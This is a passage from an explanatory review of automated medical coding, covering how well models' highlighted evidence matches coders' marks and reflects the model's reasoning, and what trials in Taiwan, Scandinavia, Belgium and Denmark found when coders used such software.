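| Model | Token precision | Token recall | Token F1 | Exact span F1 |
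|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 17.8 | 27.5 | 21.4 | 7.1 |
| EffectiveCAN | 40.1 | 33.2 | 36.2 | 25.3 |
| EffectiveCAN, trained on marked evidence | 40.5 | 46.3 | 43.0 | 27.8 |

CAML's score is unreliable because one of its three runs did far better than the others. The extra training raised EffectiveCAN's recall of the coders' words by 13 points and hardly changed its precision. Its F1 rose from 47.7 to 56.8 on position-independent token match, so much of the remaining shortfall comes from highlighting a different mention of the same condition.

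For example, the coder marked "Acute Renal Failure" for code 584.9. Before the extra training, the model highlighted "Renal" and "creatinine". Afterwards it highlighted the full diagnosis, which, unlike a creatinine value, can support the code.

The agreement between the two inpatient coders in their first round gives a rough idea of how high a score could reasonably be. Their overlap was 0.65 on Hooper's measure, which is calculated like the Jaccard score and corresponds to an F1 of about 79 out of 100. The best model scores well below that.

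The trained model's main weakness was longer phrases. Cheng and colleagues checked 50 pieces of its evidence and found that it matched 30 of 33 single-word passages exactly, but only 3 of 17 longer ones. It often found only part of the phrase, such as "compartment" for "compartment syndrome of left lower extremity". A coder reading on screen would see the rest of the phrase beside the highlight, so a partial match may not slow them down much. Partial matches matter more if the hospital stores only the highlighted words as proof, especially for a code such as I50.23, which depends on every part of a long phrase.

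### Similar scores without marked evidence

Marking evidence is expensive, and it would have to be repeated for each country's version of the ICD. Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024) looked for a cheaper method in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*. They also retested supervised attention on a modified PLM-ICD, training each version of the model ten times with different random seeds.

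They also tested methods based on gradients, which measure how strongly the score for a code would respond to a small change in each word's vector. Their own method, AttInGrad, multiplies the attention weight by a gradient score, so a word ranks high only if both are high. These are the token F1 scores on the same 61 summaries:

| Source of the highlights | Trained on codes alone | Also trained on marked evidence |
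|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 | 42.2 |
| Gradients (InputXGrad) | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 43.0 |

The first row shows the same gain that Cheng and colleagues found, this time on a different kind of network. But AttInGrad came within a point of supervised attention without any training on marked evidence. It also left 3 percent of cases without a highlight, compared with 21 percent for attention alone.

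Training on marked evidence barely changed the gradient scores (middle row). If it had taught the model to use better clues, those scores should have improved too. Edin and colleagues therefore suspect that the training mainly corrects a fault in attention as a source of highlights.

Part of that fault is that attention often gave high weights to punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits. These make up 32 percent of the tokens in the test summaries but only 6 percent of those the coders marked. The training runs where this happened most had the worst highlights. When Edin and colleagues set the scores of these tokens to zero, the F1 for attention rose from 36.5 to 40.2. They think the network may store information about the surrounding words in these tokens, in places that vary from one run to the next. Two hospitals that trained the same model on the same records could therefore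 get noticeably different highlights.

### How close the misses are

A hospital can't tell from an F1 of 43 how often the highlight would lead a coder to the right place. *The Anatomy of Evidence*, by researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IAIS, addresses this with a simpler set of categories. The researchers took Edin and colleagues' best model trained on marked evidence and their best model trained without it. They used AttInGrad to produce the highlights and compared them with the coders' marks in 586 cases from the 61 test summaries.

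| Category | What the model highlighted |
|---|---|
| Exact match | The same words as the coder |
| Proximate match | At least one word of every marked passage, with any other highlights within ten tokens |
| Partial match | Some of the coder's words, but it missed a whole passage or highlighted text further away |
| No match | None of the coder's words |
| Empty | Nothing |

The model trained on marked evidence highlighted at least one of the coder's words in about 80 percent of cases. Exact matches were much less common. The other model had fewer exact matches and more empty results, but the two models' results fell into the same category in 74 percent of cases.

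Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, then read the highlights that shared no words with the coder's marks. They judged that 46 percent of these highlights meant the same as the marked text for the model trained on marked evidence, and 53 percent for the other model. They accepted differences such as "obese" for "obesity". Counting these highlights as relevant would bring the share of relevant highlights close to 90 percent for the better model. That figure is generous, because a partial match can include misleading text, and the researchers compared the phrases without reading the surrounding sentences. Professional coders might have been stricter, as they were in the test by Kim and colleagues.

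Some of the errors would matter to a coder. For high blood pressure, a model highlighted "ACE", part of the name of a drug class, as well as "hypertension". For shingles it added the drug acyclovir, and for depression it added "anxiety". A drug can be a clue to a diagnosis, but doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition. Both models also failed on "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" in capital letters, which the software had split into nine fragments.

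The coders' marks show why some codes are easier than others. Coders marked evidence for high blood pressure 133 times but used only eight different wordings. For a history of nicotine dependence, they marked 20 passages with 19 different wordings, which may help explain why that code is also one of the hardest to predict on MIMIC-III-50. Most codes shared little or no wording with their marked evidence, but a few, such as snoring, matched almost completely. A simple search can find the evidence for those few codes, which helps explain how word matching did about as well as CAML in 2018.

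Coders can't use the model's confidence to tell good highlights from bad ones. For the model trained on marked evidence, the average probability was 0.61 for codes with exact matches and 0.69 for codes with partial matches. Models were more likely to have missed the code when they highlighted only a few words, so the amount of highlighted text was more informative than confidence.

### Choosing a method, and the highlights nobody has scored

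*The Anatomy of Evidence* recommends training on marked evidence if a hospital needs the exact words, and suggests that the expense may be unnecessary if highlights only have to guide coders to the right place. The method that skips this training still needs some marked charts, because Edin and colleagues used them to set the cut-off. The paper also recommends highlighting whole words, since a fragment such as "pirin" from "aspirin" is hard to understand, and removing duplicates if coders don't want to see the same diagnosis repeated.

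Language models that write out their evidence now reach a similar level. In *From Documents to Spans*, an 8-billion-parameter model's evidence overlapped with the MDACE marks 74.5 percent of the time, or 54.2 percent when the overlap had to exceed half of the combined words. That paper describes MDACE as the only public coding dataset with evidence marked by experts, so nearly all of these results depend on records from one Boston hospital.

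*The Anatomy of Evidence* warns against training on the inpatient charts and testing on the professional-fee ones, because the same documents appear in both. It also asks researchers to report how many wrong codes a model suggests. MDACE has no marked evidence for wrong codes, so a program can't score the text a model highlights for them. Of the 586 test cases, 212 were codes that the better-matching model had failed to predict, so a hospital coder would never see highlights for them. The test cases left out all the codes that the model had wrongly suggested, even though a coder would see those highlights.

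## Whether the model relied on the text it shows

A highlighted passage is plausible but not faithful if it convinces a coder but the model assigned the code for some other reason. A coder who sees a passage that supports a correct code can confirm it without knowing the model's reasons. The reasons matter more when the code is wrong, and Edin and colleagues warn that a plausible but unfaithful highlight may persuade a coder to accept it.

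### What an attention weight leaves out

In CAML, each attention weight applies to a vector that represents ten words. In the cleaned version of the invented patient's summary, the ten words starting at "acute" are "acute kidney injury on day with creatinine rising from to". A model that had learned to respond to "creatinine rising" could put most of its weight on this position. If a program highlighted only the first few words, the coder would see "acute kidney injury" and assume the model had used it.

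The weight also doesn't measure how much a position adds to the code's score. CAML multiplies each weight by β · h, which can be positive, negative or zero. In the earlier three-position example for 584.9 (acute kidney failure), the creatinine and furosemide passages both had a weight of 0.15, but the furosemide passage added 0.15 to the total and the creatinine passage added nothing. The diagnosis added 3.45. Highlights based on weights would make the creatinine and furosemide passages look equally important.

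Later models combine information from more distant text. LAAT passes information across the whole summary, and in PLM-ICD every word in a segment can affect the others. The vector at one word, or even at a comma, can therefore hold information about a diagnosis several lines away.

### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention on several language tasks, two of which used MIMIC-III discharge summaries. In one, the model had to predict whether a summary had a diabetes code. In the other, it had to predict whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic. The main network was a bidirectional LSTM, the type that LAAT uses.

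They first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the prediction after deleting the word. On the two coding tasks, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between 0.38 and 0.47. A value of 0.4 means two measures put about 70 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients was 0.68 to 0.81, which suggests that mixing in context causes much of the disagreement.

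They then held the rest of the network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. They often found such weights, so two very different highlights could accompany nearly the same prediction. But when the model judged that a summary had a diabetes code, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words identify diabetes almost by themselves.

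Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights substituted afterwards are not a fair alternative. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. Wiegreffe had co-written the CAML paper.

In one experiment, a complete second model was trained to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. On the diabetes task it had an F1 of 0.775, and its attention weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.41 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. An equally accurate model could therefore highlight different words.

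Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them, by giving them to a simple network that reads each word without its neighbours. The alternative weights in this test came from a more extreme version of the second model.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes F1 | Anaemia F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
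| From the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The diabetes column is good evidence that the original weights mark informative words. The anaemia column is weaker evidence because the alternative weights did just as well.

The two papers are easier to reconcile for coding than their titles suggest. Attention weights can indicate which words matter for a code, but they can't establish that a model made a particular prediction because of the words it highlights. Neither paper tested a model that assigns many codes at once, and Jain and Wallace drew firm conclusions only about recurrent networks, which CAML is not. In August 2026, Tangudomkit and colleagues still described the question as debated.

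### Testing a highlight by deleting text

A more direct test is to change the text and run the model again. For example, a model might give code 584.9 a probability of 0.90 on the full summary, 0.35 without the highlighted words, and 0.80 with only the highlighted words.

comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words the model relied on should lower the score. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because those words alone should give nearly the same prediction. The next table compares this highlight with a poor one for the same code.

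| Highlighted text | Full text | Highlight removed | Highlight alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "acute kidney injury" | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| "furosemide held for two days" | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

Repetition can make a faithful highlight look unfaithful. If the summary names the kidney injury four times and the program highlights one mention, deleting that mention may barely change the score, even though the model used it. Researchers also have to compare highlights of the same length, because a program that highlighted the entire summary would have a perfect sufficiency of zero.

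The edited text is also unlike the training data. A model trained on 1,500-word summaries may respond unpredictably to three isolated words, and part of the change in its score may come from the unfamiliar input. Comparing different models this way is also risky, and Edin and colleagues consider a closely related measure unsuitable for that purpose.

A highlight can pass both tests and still show a bad reason for the code. If a model wrongly assigned pneumonia because of the words "antibiotics started", highlighting those words would still be faithful.

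### Gradients, alone and combined with attention

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions using attention to get faithful word weights when other methods exist for that purpose. It recommends input saliency methods, many of them gradient-based, which trace a prediction back to the input words.

InputXGrad, the gradient method that Edin and colleagues tested, multiplies each number in a word's vector by its gradient (how quickly the code's score changes with that number) and takes the length of the resulting vector. If the vector for "kidney" is (2, 1) and its gradient is (0.3, −0.4), the products are (0.6, −0.4) and the length is √(0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.72.

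Their AttInGrad multiplies this number by the attention weight:

| Token | Attention weight | InputXGrad | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kidney" | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.144 |
| comma | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

Attention alone would highlight the comma first, but the combined score puts "kidney" far ahead. Edin and colleagues developed the method after noticing that attention and gradients were often unreliable but rarely failed in the same places.

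InputXGrad and AttInGrad both use a length, which is never negative, so neither can distinguish a word that raised the score from one that lowered it. A program could highlight "ruled out" as evidence for pneumonia when those words had counted against the code. The highlights may also be unstable. *DARE* (2023) reports that, on three medical datasets, small, medically plausible changes to a text could shift the importance scores of its words.

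Some other methods repeatedly hide words and record how the score changes, which is closer to a deletion test. Edin and colleagues found two of them, LIME and KernelSHAP, too slow for the main comparison because explaining a single summary took about 45 minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

### Faithfulness in the 2024 experiments

Edin and colleagues found no earlier coding study that had tested whether explanations were faithful. They ran deletion tests on the modified PLM-ICD from their plausibility experiments, using the same 61 summaries and ten training runs. They ranked the tokens for each code and hid more and more of the highest-ranked ones, up to 100. To test sufficiency, they kept at most the top 100 and hid the rest.

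They averaged the drops in the score and divided the average by the score on the full text. On this scale, the 0.55 and 0.10 in the example above become 0.61 and 0.11.

| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness, trained on codes alone | Sufficiency, trained on codes alone | Comprehensiveness, also trained on marked evidence | Sufficiency, also trained on marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
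| Attention | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| InputXGrad | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| AttInGrad | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

Attention did far better than a random ranking, so its highlights showed text that mattered to the model. AttInGrad was better than attention on both tests, though its lead in comprehensiveness was small compared with the differences between training runs. Gradients alone had the best sufficiency.

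Training on evidence that coders had marked made attention highlights more plausible, as the previous section described, but their sufficiency worsened from 0.29 to 0.42. A hospital that chose software by how closely its highlights matched coders' marks could therefore end up with less faithful highlights. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sufficiency scores varied a lot between runs and the models compared were trained differently.

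Attention's tendency to fall on punctuation also affected faithfulness. Across the ten runs, comprehensiveness was lower when punctuation and similar tokens appeared more often among the top five, with a correlation stronger than −0.8. If the network does store information about other words at these positions, hiding a comma in the input removes little of that information, because the words it came from stay in the text.

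They also tried to make the model itself rely less on irrelevant words. Token masking first finds a mask that hides about 90 percent of the input while keeping the predictions nearly the same, then trains the model to give the same answer with and without the mask. Combined with AttInGrad, this produced a token F1 of 41.9 against the coders' marks, about the same as supervised attention, and a much better sufficiency of 0.18, without reducing coding accuracy.

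Edin and colleagues could not establish why this training helped. Their check on whether the model actually used fewer words was inconclusive. They also tested only one type of network, on records from one hospital. They recommend working on faithfulness first and then training models to reason more as coders do, because when a model reasons badly, an explanation of its prediction can look good only if it hides that reasoning.

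### The 2025 comparison of three kinds of evidence

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* introduced RD-IV-10, a set of 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries with marked evidence for ICD-10 codes. A rationale is the text offered in support of a code. The MDACE coders coded each stay from scratch, but the RD-IV-10 annotators received the hospital's codes and looked for text to support them. They marked 5,391 passages, about 36 per summary, including drugs and indirect mentions.

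The annotators found no support for about 8 percent of the codes. The researchers attribute this mostly to coding errors, although some of the evidence may have been in notes that the annotators did not see. One annotator with a bachelor's degree in medicine marked the evidence in all the summaries, and a second did so for some of the codes in 13 of them. The token F1 between the two was 53 out of 100, so the marks are an imprecise standard.

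The researchers ran deletion tests on CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD and measured the loss of coding accuracy instead of the change in one code's probability. PLM-ICD kept most of its accuracy when given only the 200 tokens with the most attention, which made up 11 to 16 percent of the text. Precision at 5 fell by about 10 percent on the 50-code sets, and precision at 8 fell by about 25 percent on the full sets.

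Removing the most-attended tokens hurt LAAT most and PLM-ICD less, which the researchers attribute to PLM-ICD's ability to find clues in the remaining text. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean either that the highlighted text was poorly chosen or that the model had other evidence to use.

To measure plausibility, they compared the models' attention with two other kinds of rationale. One came from entity linking, which finds terms that name a condition and maps them to codes. The other came from language models, which received a summary, a code and its description, and had to copy out the relevant text. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 against the annotators' marks on 64 summaries.

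| Source of the rationale | Token F1 | Exact span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 30.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 27.8 | 18.6 |
| Entity linking | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| LAAT attention, 200 tokens per code | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| PLM-ICD attention, 200 tokens per code | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| CAML attention, 200 tokens per code | 3.1 | 0.1 |

The language models' lead is real, but the 200-token setting exaggerates it. PLM-ICD highlighted 173,633 tokens and the annotators marked 12,517, so even a perfect ranking could not have scored above 13. The model needs about 200 tokens to reproduce most of its accuracy, but a coder checking a code wants to read only a few words.

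### Training on a language model's highlights

The researchers also had Gemini mark evidence in about 122,000 MIMIC-IV summaries and used the marks to train other models. Marking that many by hand would have been very expensive. One method added a term to PLM-ICD's loss that pushed its attention toward the words Gemini had chosen. Coding accuracy barely changed (micro-F1 from 73.4 to 73.3), and token F1 against the human marks rose only from 9.5 to 10.6, with 50 tokens highlighted per code.

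The second method was to train a model to label each passage with the code it supports, or with no code. With 5,000 training summaries, the model's exact span F1 was 26.5, against 18.2 for Gemini and 4.1 for PLM-ICD. Its coding micro-F1 was slightly lower than that of a PLM-ICD model in the same comparison (67.8 against 68.2), and its macro-F1 was much lower (53.5 against 61.1).

In this design, the model can assign a code only by labelling a passage with it, which links the code to the text more strongly than an attention weight does. The passage doesn't fully explain the decision, because the surrounding words also affect its label. The researchers did not run deletion tests on this model.

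### When a language model quotes the record

Language models can write a code and quote the text that supposedly supports it. A program can check that the quotation exists by searching the record for it, but models sometimes change the wording. Gemini did so even though the prompt told it three times to keep the text as written. The 2025 researchers therefore wrote a program that finds the closest passage in the record and scores the match:

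match = shared words / words in the quotation + shared words / words in the passage

If the model writes "diagnosis type 2 diabetes" and the closest passage is "diagnosis diabetes", the match score is 2/4 + 2/2 = 1.5. An exact copy scores 2, and the researchers required a score above 1.7.

Of roughly 6.2 million passages that Gemini produced, 93 percent were almost identical to text in the record. Just under 3 percent scored below 0.1, meaning the program found no recognisable source. Filtering out bad matches matters because they can take in long stretches of irrelevant text. In a separate run, token F1 against the human marks was 14.0 with every match included and 33.4 with only exact copies. Gemini 2 Flash is an old model, and current ones may copy more reliably.

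Genuine quotations attached to the wrong code are harder to catch. A text search would accept "Pneumonia", quoted from "Pneumonia ruled out", as evidence for J18.9. On the 64 summaries, only 27 percent of the words Gemini quoted for a code were ones the annotators had marked for that code. Many of the others may be harmless extra context, but some were wrong. For an inflammatory disorder of the scrotum, Gemini correctly quoted several mentions of a scrotal abscess but also quoted "Perineal abscess", which is in a different part of the body.

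The human marks contain similar mistakes. For Z79.01, long-term use of anticoagulants, the annotators marked aspirin and clopidogrel, which have other codes in ICD-10-CM. When the researchers put these marks in Gemini's prompt as examples, its token F1 for the code rose from 35.8 to 45.8. Part of that gain may come from copying the annotators' error.

*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes two kinds of error in which the note supports a code, but not adequately. Models often coded symptoms when the note already gave their cause, and they coded suspected conditions, which outpatient rules discourage. In both cases, the model could quote the note accurately. Having a model reconsider the code alongside similar ones corrected some errors.

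The KREL system checks the evidence in its final step, where the language model uses the located passages and the full note to rate each candidate code as supported, possible or not supported. Chen and colleagues keep the codes rated supported or possible. Reading the whole note should help the model notice when a diagnosis was "ruled out", but the model can repeat an earlier misreading when it checks its own work.

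A model may quote an accurate and relevant passage that was not its reason for choosing the code. It can assign the code for acute kidney injury because creatinine doubled, then quote a sentence that names the diagnosis. In the Gemini experiment, the researchers supplied the code, so the quotations could not explain why a model had chosen it. A model asked to support a wrong code might also quote text that seems to justify it.

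A deletion test would also work on a language model. For the invented patient, a tester could remove "Acute kidney injury on day 3" and have the model code the summary again. If it still assigned N17.9, it would probably be relying on the creatinine values, which can't support the code without a doctor's diagnosis. The 2025 researchers ran deletion tests only on CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD, so the high plausibility scores they reported for language models are not evidence of faithfulness.

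## What happened when hospital coders used automated coding

Software can score well against stored codes and still be little help to a coder. Researchers have therefore also compared coders' work with and without it. The main trial took place at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, in late 2024. Earlier, smaller trials gave conflicting results on whether the software saves time, improves the codes, or does both.

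### Earlier trials

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, trained a model on notes from National Taiwan University Hospital and tested it with eight coders on 60 discharge notes from another hospital. The coders worked through 40 notes by hand and were shown the model's codes for the other 20. A ninth, more experienced coder supplied the correct answers. With the model's codes, the coders' median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922, but their median time per note hardly changed, going from 5 minutes 39 seconds to 5 minutes 43 seconds.

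Six of the eight coders improved, one from 0.652 to 0.892. The most accurate coder fell from 0.980 to 0.951. The two batches contained different notes, so an easier second batch may explain part of the gain. NTUH now uses a large language model to suggest diagnosis and procedure codes to its coders.

The trial in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* had nearly the opposite result. Fifteen participants in Norway and Sweden each coded ten longer notes and ten shorter ones online, using a tool called Easy-ICD for one length and coding the other by hand. The tool saved an estimated 123 seconds per note, or 46 percent, on the longer notes, which averaged 307 words, but no measurable time on the shorter ones. Participants chose the correct code for 103 of 150 notes with the tool and 92 of 150 without it, but the gain was not statistically significant for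 either length. The tool covered only 415 codes for digestive diseases, and even the longer notes were about a fifth as long as a typical MIMIC-III summary.

Gao and colleagues report that coders using their Chinese system, CliniCoCo, took 40 percent less time on average, and that the F1 of senior coders rose from 0.72 to above 0.93.

The Kaohsiung hospital had also tried automated coding before its trial. In *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a screen that showed coders the predicted codes with relevant keywords from the record. Their best model had an F1 of 0.667 on the test set and 0.621 on cases from February to April 2023. The second figure covers only 2,632 of 15,756 discharges, because the researchers excluded stays outside Taiwan's DRG scheme and those with incomplete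 records.

### Ten coders and 10,688 summaries

Dai and colleagues ran the full trial from October to December 2024 and published it in April 2026. Eleven certified coders enrolled. One, who was close to retirement, refused to use the AI interface and withdrew. The other ten had an average of 12 years' experience.

Over 13 weeks, each coder worked either manually or with one of three models, switching from week to week on a random schedule. HAN, a hierarchical attention network, is a classifier that weights the words in each sentence and then the sentences. PubMedGPT-2 and BioMistral are language models that write out the codes, and BioMistral is much larger, with 7 billion parameters. All three models were trained on the hospital's own summaries from 2019 to 2021. The coders knew when they had AI help but not which model supplied it.

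The software timed each case from when the coder opened the interface until they saved the codes. The researchers collected 12,455 summaries, and 10,688 passed their quality checks. Coders were faster with each of the three models than by hand, and every difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The next table shows the time saved with each model and the model's accuracy on the trial's summaries, counting all codes.

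| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedGPT-2 | 0.702 | 0.423 | 0.528 | Most |
| BioMistral | 0.784 | 0.727 | 0.754 | Second |
| HAN | 0.335 | 0.166 | 0.222 | Least |

More accurate models did not always save coders more time. PubMedGPT-2 missed more than half of the codes but saved more time than BioMistral, which missed about a quarter. Two thirds of the codes HAN suggested were wrong, but coders still finished sooner with it than by hand. Checking and deleting wrong codes should take time, so something other than good suggestions probably explains part of the saving.

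### Why the time savings are hard to interpret

Timing is one possible explanation. Coders used AI assistance for 37 percent of their summaries in October, 80 percent in November and 91 percent in December. If they coded similar numbers each month, about two thirds of the manual cases date from October, while most of the assisted ones date from November and December. Any change over those months, such as a seasonal shift in patients or coders becoming more practiced with the interface, would look like an effect of AI. Practice is a less likely explanation because the coders had been able to use the interface without AI since February 2023. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the problem but did not adjust for the week in which each case was coded.

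They interpret the rise to 91 percent as a sign that coders adopted the system quickly, but it may also reflect the trial's schedule. If the schedule had given equal time to manual work and each of the three models, AI assistance would have been about 75 percent every month. The actual schedule was not perfectly balanced, partly because Taiwan switched to a new version of ICD-10-CM and the trial had to stop early.

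The statistical test also treated each summary as an independent observation. A coder who works quickly on one summary tends to work quickly on the next, so with only ten coders the evidence is weaker than 10,688 cases would suggest. Knowing that AI was present may also have changed the coders' pace.

Dai and colleagues conclude that the coders saved time while keeping their accuracy. But the accuracy figures in the paper's main text are for the models, and they treat the codes the coders recorded as the correct answers. If a coder accepted a wrong code, the model that suggested it was scored as correct. Measuring the coders' accuracy would have required an independent coder to code a sample of the same summaries without seeing the models' or the coders' codes, and the main text reports no such check.

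### Coders' ratings of the model that highlighted key terms

During the trial, a short survey appeared at random while coders were working and collected 1,947 usable ratings. BioMistral received the largest share of favourable ratings, followed by PubMedGPT-2 and HAN. Coders with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied than the most senior coders, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that experienced coders may use the output to check their own work, while junior coders may be unsure how to judge it.

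HAN was the only one of the three models whose interface the paper describes as explainable, because it highlighted key terms for the codes it predicted. Coders gave it low ratings, but they may have disliked the codes, the highlights or both. HAN was by far the least accurate model. Two thirds of its codes were wrong, and the text highlighted for a wrong code doesn't support that code. Separating the two explanations would take a trial in which coders use the same model with and without highlighting.

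### The same models at a second hospital

Dai and colleagues also ran the models, without retraining them, on 2021 and 2022 summaries from Taitung MacKay Memorial Hospital, on the other side of Taiwan. No coders took part in this test. The table shows F1 scores.

| Model | Kaohsiung trial, all codes | Taitung, all codes | Kaohsiung trial, 50 most frequent | Taitung, 50 most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
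| BioMistral | 0.754 | 0.620 | 0.878 | 0.746 |
| PubMedGPT-2 | 0.528 | 0.356 | 0.647 | 0.459 |
| HAN | 0.222 | 0.197 | 0.338 | 0.318 |

BioMistral, the model the researchers had chosen, lost 13 points on both measures. At Taitung, a third of the codes it assigned were wrong, and it missed 42 percent of the correct ones. Giving it more sections of each record and removing near-duplicate summaries from its training data raised its F1 there only to 0.636. An ordinary BERT classifier did much worse, and its precision fell from 0.875 to 0.137.

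Doctors at Kaohsiung usually put the codeable conditions under "discharge diagnosis", while those at Taitung spread the clues across the record. The file format was not the main obstacle, because both hospitals used the same document standard. Some codes in the newer records, such as Z86.16 for a past COVID-19 infection, were missing from the training data, so the models couldn't produce them.

### What coders at Liège made of the AI's extra diagnoses

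At the university hospital in Liège, Belgium, professional coders worked as usual and a commercial system, Solventum 360, coded the same stays separately. *Comparing Human and AI-Derived DRG Severity of Illness Using OMOP CDM* (Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo, 2026) reports the results for 18,515 stays from the first half of 2025. Belgium funds its hospitals partly through DRGs subdivided by severity of illness. The software and the coders arrived at the same DRG for 10,312 stays, or 56 percent.

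The researchers then selected 2,563 stays in which the software's codes gave a higher severity than the coders' codes. A panel of 25 professional coders read the full records and judged whether the extra diagnoses were real or invented by the software. Heirman and colleagues write that "a substantial proportion" were valid diagnoses that the original coders had missed. Their poster, *AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity*, uses the word "many". Neither source gives a count, so the study shows that the software found real omissions but not how many of its additions a coder should expect to reject.

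The valid additions had financial consequences. After removing the diagnoses the panel rejected, the researchers calculated that the higher severity justified the equivalent of 7.67 more hospital beds.

The panel read only the stays where the software assigned a higher severity than the coders did. In stays where it assigned a lower severity, the software may have missed diagnoses that the coders had found, and the review couldn't detect those misses. The panel also saw the original coding, so its judgments were not blind.

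*Impact van AI-Ondersteunde Codering op Casemix op Personeelsbestaffing*, a Dutch-language poster on the same study, also reports that the software had trouble identifying the principal diagnosis, for example by confusing a symptom with the disease behind it or by failing to choose among several conditions. The researchers saw no saving in time or staff. They recommend combining the software with human coders, because the software alone was unreliable and the coders alone left diagnoses out.

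### How often an uncoded diagnosis is real

A Danish study includes the kind of count that the Liège reports lack, although no coders used the software. Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues (2026), in *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives*, trained a model on the records of 1.8 million patients in eastern Denmark from 2006 to 2016. They then looked for patients the model had flagged as having one of three conditions that hospital staff had not coded, and read 50 randomly chosen records for each condition.

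| Condition | Uncoded cases the model found | Supported by the record, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempts and self-harm | 917 | 86% |
| Overweight and obesity | 6,551 | 76% |
| High blood pressure | 25,529 | 74% |

With 50 records per condition, each percentage could be off by about 12 points in either direction. In a further 10 percent of the blood pressure cases, patients took blood pressure drugs but had no diagnosis in their notes. In the United States, this would call for a query to the doctor.

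At the usual threshold, the model found only 21 percent of the suicide cases that hospital staff had coded. It highlighted the right words, including explicit mentions of a suicide attempt, but gave those cases low probabilities. Edin and colleagues think it learned to under-code because staff had left many similar cases in the training data uncoded. Danish hospitals receive no payment for these codes, so staff have little financial reason to record them. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 recovered more cases.

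Two of the researchers work at Corti, which sells coding software. The codes also came from doctors and medical secretaries, and professional coders might have missed fewer diagnoses.

### Products that code without a coder

Solventum, the company behind the system in the Liège study, advertises autonomous coding figures from February 2026 that show 83 percent of cases qualifying for automation, 75 percent automated, and accuracy of at least 95 percent. These figures evidently come from other kinds of care, because Solventum lists inpatient autonomous coding as "coming soon". It plans to start with common payment groups whose cases are simple.

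A hospital should ask who decided what counted as correct, and whether the 95 percent refers to cases or to codes. Errors in individual codes add up over a stay, as the earlier example with 14 codes showed.

The Liège study is the closest outside evidence on Solventum's software for inpatients. Heirman and colleagues concluded that autonomous coding of routine hospital stays was not yet reliable enough. The vendor's figures describe different work, so the study doesn't contradict them, but it is a reason not to assume they will carry over to inpatients.

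On October 2, AKASA (2026) announced a platform under the headline "First Autonomous AI Platform for Coding and Documentation". The platform covers documentation as well as coding, so the earlier caution about software-drafted notes may also apply to it.

The Next Web (2026) reported that the research behind Corti's Symphony drew on 1.8 million patient encounters. That figure probably comes from the Danish study, which had 1.8 million patients but tested a different system, a classifier. Symphony uses four language-model agents, and its published results come from much smaller tests.

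In the Danish study, the model matched every code that staff had assigned in 54.6 percent of cases. Edin and colleagues conclude that it could automate about half of all coding, but they counted only the broad category, such as N17 for acute kidney failure. A version trained on fewer patients matched all the most detailed codes in 33.2 percent of cases. To automate even that third safely, a hospital would need a reliable way to identify those cases before anyone checked them.

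### Do coders accept wrong suggestions?

None of the coding trials measured this directly. Easy-ICD recorded whether participants accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion, but the published results cover only time, accuracy and satisfaction. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021). Eighteen clinicians from nine US institutions marked the medical concepts in clinical notes and linked each to one of more than 400,000 standard terms. Like ICD coding, the task combines finding the relevant words with choosing from a very long list.

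Each clinician worked for about eight hours while the researchers varied how much help the software gave and how accurate it was. In one setup, the clinician selected a phrase and the software offered ten possible terms. The clinicians usually noticed when none of the ten was right and searched for a better term. They were more likely to settle for a poor match when they had expected the right term to be on the list.

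In the other form, the software marked common phrases in advance and filled in the terms. The clinicians corrected wrong terms, but they were slightly more reluctant to correct marks that were on the wrong words, and they added fewer marks of their own. In the exit survey, they said they had been thorough and did not mention any change in how they worked. Clinicians who had done well without help were no less prone to these lapses.

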